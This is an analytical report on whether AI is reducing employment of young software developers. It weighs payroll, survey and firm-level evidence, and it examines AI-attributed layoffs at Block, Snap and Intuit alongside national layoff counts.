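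## Are new developers losing out more than experienced ones?

In payroll records from a large group of American firms, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen sharply since OpenAI released ChatGPT, while the number of older developers has grown. It is much less certain that AI is the cause. Young people have also lost ground in graduate jobs that AI affects less, and the difference between jobs more and less exposed to AI shrinks by half to two-thirds when researchers allow for education.

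Most of the evidence comes from the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found much smaller changes in base pay than in employment.

### The payroll records

ADP runs the payroll for American firms that together employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used only firms with unbroken records from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. Using the same firms throughout keeps companies that join or leave ADP from being counted as a rise or fall in jobs. A second set of firms, with records back to 2018, let the researchers check what was happening before the pandemic.

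The sample has too many large firms and too few shops and restaurants to match the American economy. Its total employment grew by 6.3 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the national rate, perhaps because firms that survive for years tend to be the growing ones. It also includes no new companies, so it leaves out a graduate who joins a start-up founded in 2024.

ADP sorts more than 7,000 job titles into occupations. About 30 per cent of workers had no recorded title, and the researchers filled these gaps where they could from the same person's earlier or later titles. They then ranked the occupations by AI exposure and split the ranking into fifths. The exposure scores came from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had GPT-4 rate how susceptible each of an occupation's tasks was to a language model and checked its ratings against people's. Software developers, accountants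 and customer service representatives are in the most exposed fifth, and cleaners and home health aides are in the least exposed.

Each fifth has the same number of occupations, but the most exposed fifth has 38 per cent of the people in the sample and the least exposed has 6 per cent.

The study uses age in place of experience, dividing developers into six groups from 22–25 to 50 and over. A 38-year-old who retrained as a developer last year would therefore count as experienced.

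### A gap of 19 per cent

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues combine these figures into a kept-pace gap, with the less exposed jobs as the comparison group:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

Suppose the exposed occupations employed 1,000 young people in November 2022. With 10 per cent growth they would now employ 1,100, but they employ only 890, a shortfall of 210, or 19 per cent of 1,100. Only 110 of that shortfall is a fall in employment. The other 100 are jobs that growth would have added.

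The calculation assumes that exposed jobs would otherwise have grown as fast as the others. That is a strong assumption, because the others include warehouse labourers, nursing assistants and registered nurses, and an ageing population needs more nurses whatever happens to software. But extra demand for nurses and warehouse staff should have opened a gap among older workers too, and it did not. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths of jobs grew by about 10 per cent, much as it did in less exposed jobs.

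The gap is widening, but more slowly than a comparison of the paper's successive versions might suggest. The first version, in August 2025, reported a 13 per cent decline, and in November 2025 Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 16 per cent. Both figures came from a statistical model that removed changes affecting a whole firm, so they are not comparable with the latest figure of 19 per cent. Measured in the same way as that figure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025 and grew by four percentage points in eleven months.

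Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses hardly affect the total. Employment in the most exposed fifth still grew by about 4 per cent across all ages.

### Software developers by age

Developers show the same split by age as AI-exposed workers in general. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures every month, reports that employment since November 2022 has fallen sharply among developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups and grown in the rest. Customer service representatives follow a similar pattern. Age makes little difference among stock clerks, whose work AI affects much less, and the youngest group has grown the most among home health aides.

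In the most exposed fifth as a whole, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by an average of 3.8 per cent a year, while in the least exposed fifth it grew by 2.0 per cent a year, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘It’s not going away’*, reports that the fall has sped up, from 2.8 per cent in the year to April 2024 to more than 4 per cent a year since then.

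The losses may be reaching people a little further into their careers. Lichtenberg reports a 1.7 per cent fall in a year for workers aged 31 to 34, apparently also in exposed occupations, and 2 per cent growth for those aged 35 to 40. The Stanford researchers call the evidence for people up to 34 "muted".

Age is a rough stand-in for experience, but Pave's figures, which classify software engineers by role, also show a shrinking share at entry level. Together, the two sources leave little doubt that newcomers in the United States have lost ground to experienced developers.

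### Fewer hires, not more departures

The number of young developers at a firm can fall because fewer join or because more leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears at a firm where they were not employed the month before, and a separation when a worker no longer appears there. Separations include dismissals and resignations. The researchers add up hires and separations over twelve months and divide each total by the number of workers a year earlier.

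Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 at every age and level of exposure to AI. Among young workers, the drop in separations was no smaller in highly exposed jobs than in jobs with little exposure. If firms had been replacing their young staff with AI, separations in exposed jobs should have risen, or at least fallen less. Hiring, however, fell further for young people in exposed jobs than for those in other jobs.

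A group defined by age shrinks quickly when hiring slows, because its members age out of it. Suppose a firm employs 100 developers aged 22 to 25. In a year, about 25 of them turn 26 and another 15 leave the firm, so it must hire 40 to keep the group the same size. If it hires 36, the group shrinks by 4 per cent without any dismissals. After three and a half years at that rate, the group is about 13 per cent smaller.

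Employed 24-year-old developers have not become more likely to lose their jobs, as far as these records show, but graduates looking for a first job have fewer openings.

A generally weak job market could explain the hiring gap. Rodgers and Kassens (2026), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, argue that young people are suffering from the business cycle, in a market where firms do little hiring or firing. Newcomers depend entirely on hiring, so a general slump hurts them more than people who already have jobs. It might also hurt occupations exposed to AI most, since these more often need a degree and so hire more of their recruits at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a similar gap appears in jobs that don't need a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, although they have fewer records for that age group and the numbers fluctuate.

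A shortage of young candidates could also reduce hiring while raising starting salaries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that such a shortage may be part of the reason the youngest developers' pay has grown slightly faster than their older colleagues'. The payroll records can't distinguish this from a cut in hiring of the lowest-paid juniors.

Hyman and colleagues (2026) found signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs in California unemployment insurance claims. The payroll study's conclusion about separations covers only young workers at one set of surviving firms, so both results could be right.

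### Where AI does the work

If AI is causing the fall, the fall should be larger where AI does people's tasks than where it helps people do them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by what the user wanted. Asking Claude to format a document and taking the result counts as automating a task, while asking it to explain an idea or check a database query the user has written counts as complementing the user's own work.

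Young people's employment fell in the occupations where automation made up the largest share of Claude use, but not in those with the largest share of complementary use. When the researchers accounted for both kinds of use and total use together, occupations with one standard deviation more automation had employment growth 9.8 points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds. The difference was 3.6 points at ages 26 to 30 and less than 2 points in every older group. More complementary use went with slightly faster growth among workers over 40.

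These results are the study's best evidence that AI is involved. A rise in interest rates might hurt young workers more than older ones, but there is no obvious reason why its effects would vary with how people use Claude.

The evidence is weaker for developers in particular. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation when a user pastes in a faulty program, tries Claude's correction and returns with the next error, even though the user directs the work throughout. Much of developers' AI use looks like this. The occupations with the highest automation shares also include accountants and receptionists, so developers may have little influence on the result.

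Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer a possible reason why younger workers would suffer most. AI has learned from text, so it may be better at codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, than at tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice. A new graduate has mostly codified knowledge, while a developer with fifteen years' experience also knows which shortcuts cause trouble later and whom to ask before changing the payment system.

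To test the idea, the researchers had a small OpenAI model score ADP's 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on codified and tacit knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. But the scores partly reflect the researchers' instructions, which gave programming as an example of a codified skill. When the researchers control for how many people in an occupation have degrees, the link between tacit knowledge and experienced workers' jobs remains statistically significant, but the link between codified knowledge and young workers' jobs does not.

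Geography also fits the AI explanation. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19 per cent in the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce, and it fell least in the states that use it least. The falls were also larger in the West than in the South or Midwest. But software companies are concentrated in some of the same places, so a correction after the 2021 hiring boom could produce a similar pattern.

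### Trends that predate ChatGPT

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI caused the gap.

One reason for caution is that employment in exposed and less exposed jobs was already diverging before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, when office staff could work from home and restaurants closed, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose relative to the least exposed fifth. By mid-2020 this relative employment was about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level, and it has since fallen about 30 points.

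Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that only 13 of those 30 points undo the boom. Exposed jobs were back at roughly their pre-boom position by November 2022, and a simple correction should have ended there. But the fall continued for more than three years, to about 17 points below that position.

That is a good reply to the claim that the whole gap is left over from the pandemic, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT changed anything. Relative employment fell by 13 points in the two and a half years before November 2022 and by 17 points in the three and a half years after it. That is about five points a year in both periods, so the fall did not obviously speed up when AI arrived. AI may have begun to push relative employment down just as the pandemic correction ended, or a longer decline in young people's prospects in office jobs may have begun before AI and carried on.

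### Interest rates and remote work

The researchers also tested other explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in other ways. The table shows, in percentage points, how much further employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| Allowing for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
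|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Allowing for interest rates barely changes the gap. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, so the rise in rates should have hurt the comparison group more. But the researchers took their measure of sensitivity from a study of rate changes before 2020, which mostly picks up effects on industries that make goods. They acknowledge that it may miss how higher rates hit office work in 2022.

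Newcomers learn partly by sitting near colleagues, so remote work could slow their learning and make firms gain less from hiring them. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, find that remote work explains the falling share of juniors among new hires in jobs exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on the ADP records. When they accounted for both factors, AI exposure was still associated with a falling share of juniors, but remote work was not.

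Lambert and Schindler used professional profiles and job advertisements and classified people as junior by their role, whereas the ADP researchers used different data and classified them by age. The disagreement is therefore unresolved, and it matters for developers, many of whom can work from home.

Excluding technology changed the gap little, from 19.3 points to 19.0 without computer occupations and 16.6 without technology firms. This is good evidence that over-hiring in the technology industry did not produce the whole gap. It also means that the headline figure of 19 per cent does not measure what happened to developers, since it would be much the same if none of them were in the sample.

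### Education

Differences in education between occupations are the most serious challenge to the AI explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the gap fell from 18 to 9 points among firms followed since 2018 and from 19 to 6 among those followed since 2021. The 9-point gap is only weakly significant, and the gaps that remain after all three adjustments are not statistically significant. The margin of error for the 8-point gap runs from a 19-point fall to a 3-point rise, so the data are consistent with no effect and with one as large as the original estimate.

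Young graduates may have lost ground for reasons specific to their age group. Someone who turned 22 in 2024 was finishing school when the pandemic began, and may have learned less than earlier graduates did. According to SIEPR, unemployment among new graduates in general reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years before.

But adjusting for degrees may also remove part of the effect of AI. If AI is best at what people learn on degree courses, jobs that require degrees will suffer most. The researchers therefore treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. The true effect within that range depends on why graduate jobs have done badly, which the payroll records don't show.

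In occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, young people's employment still fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, so weaker graduates cannot be the whole explanation. In occupations where more than 70 per cent have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, and exposure made much less difference. Software development is mostly a graduate occupation, so the second result is more relevant. It suggests that young developers' difficulties resemble those of other young graduates, including many whose work AI affects less.

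The result is also weaker when jobs are compared within firms. Young people in exposed jobs may work for companies that have stopped growing, so the researchers compared more and less exposed jobs at the same company in the same month. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 7 per cent in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed, and by about 11 per cent in the next fifth. Under the stricter rules for choosing firms that the researchers used in August 2025, the estimated fall for the most exposed fifth is now about 5 per cent, less than half the August estimate, and is no longer statistically significant. The researchers had since extended the data and improved the way they match job titles to occupations, and this estimate was sensitive to those changes.

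### Smaller gaps in national surveys

National surveys show the same pattern, but much more weakly. Between 2022 and 2024, the US Census Bureau's large yearly American Community Survey shows young people's employment growing 2.2 percentage points more slowly in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The margin of error for that gap includes zero. The ADP records show a gap of 13.2 points over the same period.

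Most of the disagreement between the survey and ADP's payroll records comes from education, health care and public administration. In those sectors, the survey shows young people's employment growing 24 points faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, while the payroll records show it growing 7 points more slowly. The Census Bureau's revision of its 2024 population estimates also changed the survey's weights. Counting respondents without weights roughly doubles the survey's gap, to 4.7 points, which is still far below ADP's.

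The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, which include software publishers and the firms that build systems for clients. The gap there is 23.1 points in the payroll records and 21.3 in the survey, with a margin of error that excludes zero. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs in these industries fell by 6 per cent in the payroll records and 8 per cent in the survey. The evidence that young people are losing out is therefore stronger in the industries that employ many developers than in the whole economy.

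The monthly household survey that Crane and Soto used for coders of all ages is too small to answer this question. In a typical month it reaches between 23 and 48 developers aged 22 to 25. If it happens to find 30 of them one month and 36 the next, the estimate jumps by a fifth. Swings of that size are common, so a newspaper chart of young developers' employment drawn from that survey is mostly noise.

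Tucker (2026), of the Census Bureau, used government records of hiring by age and industry. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Tucker found that hiring of young people fell in industries exposed to AI immediately after ChatGPT's release, but that some of the trends may have started earlier. Even the drop right after the release came too early to be easily attributed to AI.

### Junior hiring in other studies

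*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2026) comes closer to testing whether AI is the cause, because it uses American résumés and job advertisements to compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, junior employment fell sharply at adopting firms relative to the others, while senior employment hardly changed. The fall was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI. Tasks that AI can do also became rarer in advertisements for junior jobs within the same occupation.

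The change in advertisements is particularly useful, because a firm that was only short of money would have little reason to rewrite the junior jobs it still offered. The change also helps reconcile this study with Liu and Webber's finding that firms adopting AI did not go on to advertise fewer jobs, since a switch from junior vacancies to senior ones would not change their count.

But firms choose whether to adopt AI. A company that has decided on a small, experienced engineering team may buy AI tools and stop recruiting graduates as parts of the same plan, and the tools would then look like the cause of the drop in junior hiring. Firms that cut junior hiring in anticipation of AI, before using it much, would also count as non-adopters.

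Research from Denmark points away from AI as the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found the same age pattern as in the United States, with young workers in exposed occupations falling behind. But the changes at a firm were unrelated to whether it encouraged its staff to use AI, Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports. If AI were replacing junior staff, firms that promote it should have cut back more than firms that don't.

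Employers' encouragement is an imperfect measure of how much staff use chatbots. Staff may use them without their employer's approval, and some ignore tools that their employer recommends, as happened at the company with the 200-query quota. So the Danish result does not rule out AI as a cause, but it does make the simplest explanation, that a firm buys an assistant and then needs fewer juniors, harder to believe.

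The Danish pattern also counts against some explanations that apply only to the United States. American tax law made developers more expensive from 2022, but it can't explain why young Danes in exposed jobs fell behind as well. Remote work, higher interest rates and disrupted schooling affected both countries, so they remain possible explanations.

According to SIEPR, Klein Teeselink (2025) found that AI exposure was associated with less hiring of young workers in Britain too, with the decline beginning in 2022. The decline also started early in the American data. The fall in junior hiring is now well established in several countries, but it began before AI could plausibly have caused much of it, and researchers have yet to work out how much of the later fall is due to AI.

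## Do layoffs blamed on AI show that developers are being replaced?

Layoffs blamed on AI are weak evidence that AI is replacing developers. Counts of these layoffs rely on the reason the employer gives, which may not be the real one, and don't show how many of the jobs belonged to developers. Block, a payments company that made one of the largest such cuts of 2026, had been restructuring for two years before it attributed layoffs to AI. But some employers did dismiss people because they expected AI to take over the work, and those people have lost their jobs even if it never does.

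### What the counts include

AI-attributed layoffs are job cuts for which the employer gives AI as a reason. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies pay to help laid-off staff find new work, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and sorts them by stated reason. Its *Challenger Report* (2025) lists restructuring, closings and AI separately. A company that cuts jobs as it reorganises its engineers around coding agents could truthfully give either restructuring or AI as the reason, and its choice changes the AI total.

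The firm's overall totals in the table come from Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). The AI figures come from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

| Period | All announced cuts | Blamed on AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
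| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

AI's share of announced job cuts quadrupled in a year, partly because other cuts fell. Government cuts alone dropped by about 270,000. If employers had announced as many cuts in 2026 as in 2025, AI's share would have been 12 per cent.

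The monthly figures swing too much to be a good measure of what AI can do. Cuts blamed on AI fell by 97 per cent between May and October, while the tools kept improving. A few big announcements can determine a month's total, and November's came largely from consumer goods makers and insurers. Procter & Gamble, based in Ohio, said that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, and named AI among the reasons. Few of those cuts are likely to be developers' jobs. Announced cuts in Ohio rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later. If Challenger counted the whole plan at once, as that jump suggests, November's total includes cuts that the company will spread over four years.

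Economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs of the investment bank Goldman Sachs separately counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Challenger's total from 2023 up to the same month was about 193,000. Both counts rely on the reasons companies give for layoffs, so their agreement doesn't confirm that those reasons are true.

Both totals are small compared with all American layoffs. In most months of 2024 and 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers recorded between 1.5 and 2 million layoffs and dismissals. At that rate, the 142,393 cuts blamed on AI in 2026 would be less than 1 per cent of the total, even if employers made every cut they announced, which they don't always do.

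But as Lichtenberg points out, Goldman's count also misses hiring freezes, vacancies that companies never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. In June, Goldman separately estimated that AI's net effect was about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in the industries it affects. Challenger's AI-attributed cuts averaged about 12,000 a month from January to October, but the similarity means little because Goldman's estimate is meant to include job losses that nobody announced, while Challenger's count includes announced cuts that may not have happened yet.

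Neither count is broken down by occupation. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts for all reasons by November, more than any other industry, but they also employ salespeople, recruiters and lawyers. Developers laid off by a bank or an insurer would be counted under those industries. The only way to look for developers among the cuts is therefore through individual companies' announcements, which rarely say how many engineers are leaving.

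### Block

On 26 February 2026 Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, over 40 per cent of its workforce. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that a much smaller team using the company's AI tools could "do more and do it better", Fortune reported. Dorsey also predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year, and wrote on X that Block was not in trouble, according to Banking Dive.

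Amrita Ahuja, Block's head of finance and operations, defended the decision at more length in Estrada's *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (2026). Staff had been using goose, Block's own AI agent, for about 18 months. Ahuja said that productivity per engineer had risen 40 per cent since September, and that a risk model that once took a quarter to build had taken a fraction of that time.

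A 40 per cent gain in each engineer's output isn't enough to explain Block's cut. With that gain, about 71 engineers can do the work of 100 (100 ÷ 1.4), so a company that wanted no extra software could cut 29 per cent of its engineers. Block cut a larger share of its whole workforce, and it planned to grow.

Ahuja also told critics who blamed over-hiring to "look at the data" on gross profit per employee. It was about $500,000 in 2019, stayed there while the company hired rapidly, and then rose to $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025. Block's targets implied about $2 million for 2026. But cutting staff raises profit per employee even if total profit stays the same. Block expected gross profit to grow by 18 per cent, and dividing 1.18 times the profit among 0.6 times the staff gives 1.97 times as much per person. The layoffs and the growth target therefore account for almost all of the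 forecast doubling, whether or not Block used AI.

A better test is whether the business could keep growing with so few people, and so far it has. *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026) reports that Dorsey said in August that Block was developing and shipping products faster than before. In November the company raised its profit forecast for the year, which *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) attributes to Cash App and steady consumer spending. Results through September show that Block could manage without those employees for about seven months, but that would also be true if it had hired too many people.

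Block had probably over-hired. It grew from a few thousand employees to around 13,000, and Jack Dorsey conceded that it "over-hired during COVID", partly by building separate organisations for Square and Cash App. He said the company had corrected this in 2024, and that over-hiring was too simple an explanation because Block had also expanded into lending and banking. The cut of 4,000 took over 40 per cent of the staff, so Block must already have shrunk to about 10,000 people. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that the company had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, and that it had cut jobs repeatedly, often tying the cuts to annual performance.

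Dorsey has also given a reason for the layoffs that has little to do with writing code. In December, *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026), from the Spanish news site Qué!, reported that Dorsey said a long chain of command had slowed the flow of information and the company wanted fewer bosses. The February announcement also included "flatter teams", so this reason wasn't new. The wish for fewer bosses suggests that some of the people who left were managers.

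It isn't clear how many of the 4,000 people Block laid off were engineers. Some must have been, because Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) reports that within weeks the company rehired about four people, in engineering, recruiting and other departments. One of them said Block had blamed their layoff on "a clerical error". Rehiring so few people doesn't suggest that Block changed its mind about the layoffs. Ahuja said Block had set no cap on its headcount and expected to keep hiring, particularly in sales and AI-focused engineering.

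### Snap and Intuit

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor call Block's announcement "AI washing", or blaming AI for cuts that have other causes. They reached the same conclusion about every story of AI-driven engineering layoffs they examined, including two at other well-known companies.

Snap, the maker of Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason and said it generated 65 per cent of the company's new code. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an activist investor had been demanding cost cuts, that Snap had lost money in every full year since going public in 2017, and that its shares had fallen by more than 30 per cent in 2026. About 150 of the jobs were in the augmented reality division and covered many kinds of role. They argue that if AI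 had been the cause, the cuts should have fallen on programmers across the company.

That argument covers only 15 per cent of the cuts. Without a breakdown of the other 850 or so, we can't tell whether Snap dismissed an unusual number of engineers. The 65 per cent figure is weak evidence for the opposite view, because Microsoft's developers spent only about 11 per cent of their week coding, and 65 per cent of that is about 7 per cent of the week.

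Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, announced 3,000 job cuts in May, at about the same time as deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. The press linked the two, but the chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company was removing layers of management and roles that mostly involved coordination.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe Intuit's chief executive, who said AI was not behind the layoffs there, but not the chief executives of Block and Snap, who said it was. They have some reason to believe a denial, because a chief executive who makes one gives up whatever credit the AI explanation would bring. But a company can also gain from denying that AI is involved, for instance by reassuring the remaining staff. Narayanan and Kapoor don't give the number of engineers at Block or Snap or follow either company's later hiring.

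### Why an employer might name AI

Investors often welcome AI as an explanation for layoffs. Block's shares rose by almost 20 per cent after it announced strong results and its layoffs together. Citing AI lets a company present a cut as progress instead of admitting that it mistakenly took on too many staff. In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59 per cent of American hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because stakeholders took it better than money problems.

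The totals also suggest that some companies blamed AI for cuts they would have explained differently in 2025. In the first eleven months of 2026, AI-attributed cuts were about 88,000 higher than a year earlier, while all cuts at technology companies were only 25,000 higher. Other industries account for some of the difference, especially in November, but for most of the year the companies that blamed AI were mainly in technology. Older causes, such as the correction after the pandemic, may also have faded just as AI took their place.

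An employer can honestly blame layoffs on AI without meaning that AI now does the work. The money may have gone to AI, as the money for Teradata's raises did. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said in April that the budget for jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the people in them. A company may also have lost customers to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the examples of Chegg, which helps students with homework, and Stack Overflow, both of which laid off staff after people began asking chatbots instead. Companies that sell AI, such as IBM and SAP, may be moving staff from old products to new ones.

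The most important of these other reasons is what companies expect AI to do. In a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world, 21 per cent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and another 39 per cent had made smaller ones. Only 2 per cent had made large cuts because of AI already in use. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says that nine out of ten companies planning layoffs they attribute to AI have no tested AI system ready to do the jobs.

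"AI washing", as Narayanan and Kapoor label all this, is the wrong description of the anticipatory cuts. The executives who made them may have misjudged the technology, but they still cut jobs because of what they believed about AI. These surveys support a developer's fear of a boss with too much faith in AI better than they support a fear of the AI itself.

### Why an employer might keep quiet

Employers also have reasons not to mention AI when they explain layoffs. Estrada writes that some companies have played down any link between AI and their layoffs. Saying that AI can do the jobs of the people laid off may drive away the staff an employer most wants to keep, annoy customers or invite questions from politicians.

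The share of layoffs blamed on AI can depend heavily on who is asking, and New York is the clearest example. Large employers there must notify the state before a mass layoff, and in March 2025 the state added a box to the form for employers to tick if AI was involved. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year and none ticked it. By late May 2026 one company, the coffee maker Nespresso, had ticked it, for 46 layoffs out of about 25,000. That is 0.2 per cent, compared with Challenger's figure of 21 per cent for the whole country in 2026.

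The periods and places differ, but not by enough to explain a hundredfold gap. Some employers may be exaggerating AI's role to investors while reporting accurately to the state. Others may not tick the box for AI because doing so could attract regulators' attention. The filings make it hard to believe that AI directly caused a fifth of recent layoffs, but they don't establish that it caused almost none.

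A downturn would make it harder to tell which layoffs AI caused. Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) reports Joseph Briggs' finding that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until bad times. In a recession, an employer that replaced developers with AI agents could truthfully say that business was poor. Market and economic conditions have already overtaken AI as the reason American employers give most often for job cuts, and were cited for about 156,000 cuts by November 2026.

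### Do employers replace people by not hiring?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that layoffs are the wrong place to look for AI's effects, whatever employers say. Experienced staff know the code and the business, and a company needs that knowledge to use AI well. Dismissing them also costs money. Block paid laid-off staff 20 weeks' salary plus a week for every year of service, so a developer on $150,000 with four years there would have received about $69,000, plus another $5,000, six months of healthcare and some company shares.

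Not replacing people who leave costs a company much less than layoffs. If 15 per cent of staff leave every year and none are replaced, the company will be 40 per cent smaller in about three years, without paying severance or making headlines. This is consistent with payroll records, which show that young workers' jobs in occupations exposed to AI declined because companies hired fewer people, not because more workers left or were dismissed.

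The argument is weaker now that fewer people are leaving their employers, as Pave found. If the share of staff leaving a company each year fell from 15 to 11 per cent, it would need more than four years to shrink as much through departures alone. A company that wanted to shrink faster might prefer layoffs. Block considered a series of smaller cuts but chose a single large one, partly because Ahuja and Dorsey thought it would be better for morale.

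The main evidence that layoffs matter after all comes from Hyman and colleagues' study of Californian unemployment insurance claims, which found signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. Claims can reveal dismissals that no company announced, including at young firms that the payroll study left out, but they miss people who never claim. California is also unusual, with a large technology industry and a fifth of all the job cuts announced in the country this year, so some of the extra layoffs could come from over-hiring in technology. The workers studied also include many who have never written software. The study is a good reason not to assume that AI reduces employment only through hiring, but it doesn't show how many developers have been dismissed because of AI.

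Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that there won't be mass layoffs of engineers in the future. They divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and checking and answering for the result. AI has sped up the building, but they think people will keep doing the rest, because customers and the law will require somebody to be responsible. That is a good reason to expect companies to keep needing engineers, but it doesn't show how many they will need. The Bun port, for example, needed only one.

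### What happens to those who stay

Ahuja acknowledged that Block's remaining staff would have more work in the near term, and promised them better tools, retraining and rewards. Developers elsewhere describe the same trade when their teams shrink, but Block stated it openly.

Naoko Takeda, a data scientist on Block's Cash App team, wrote that the company had "shoved AI down everyone's throats" with "very limited gains in productivity". Takeda quit despite being offered a 75 per cent raise to stay.

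That is one post, by a data scientist rather than a developer, but the size of the offer is interesting. A company that has just dismissed thousands of people depends more on the remaining staff who know how its systems work. It would find it harder to cope if one of them left, so that person can ask for more. Layoffs that an employer blames on AI could therefore strengthen the bargaining position of some of the people who keep their jobs, at least for a few months.

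Layoffs blamed on AI may lead developers at other companies to settle for smaller raises. These developers see a profitable employer cut over 40 per cent of its staff, its share price jump and its chief executive predict that most companies will follow. Those who believe the prediction have reason to think that another job would be hard to find, even if their own employer has not dismissed anyone or mentioned AI.
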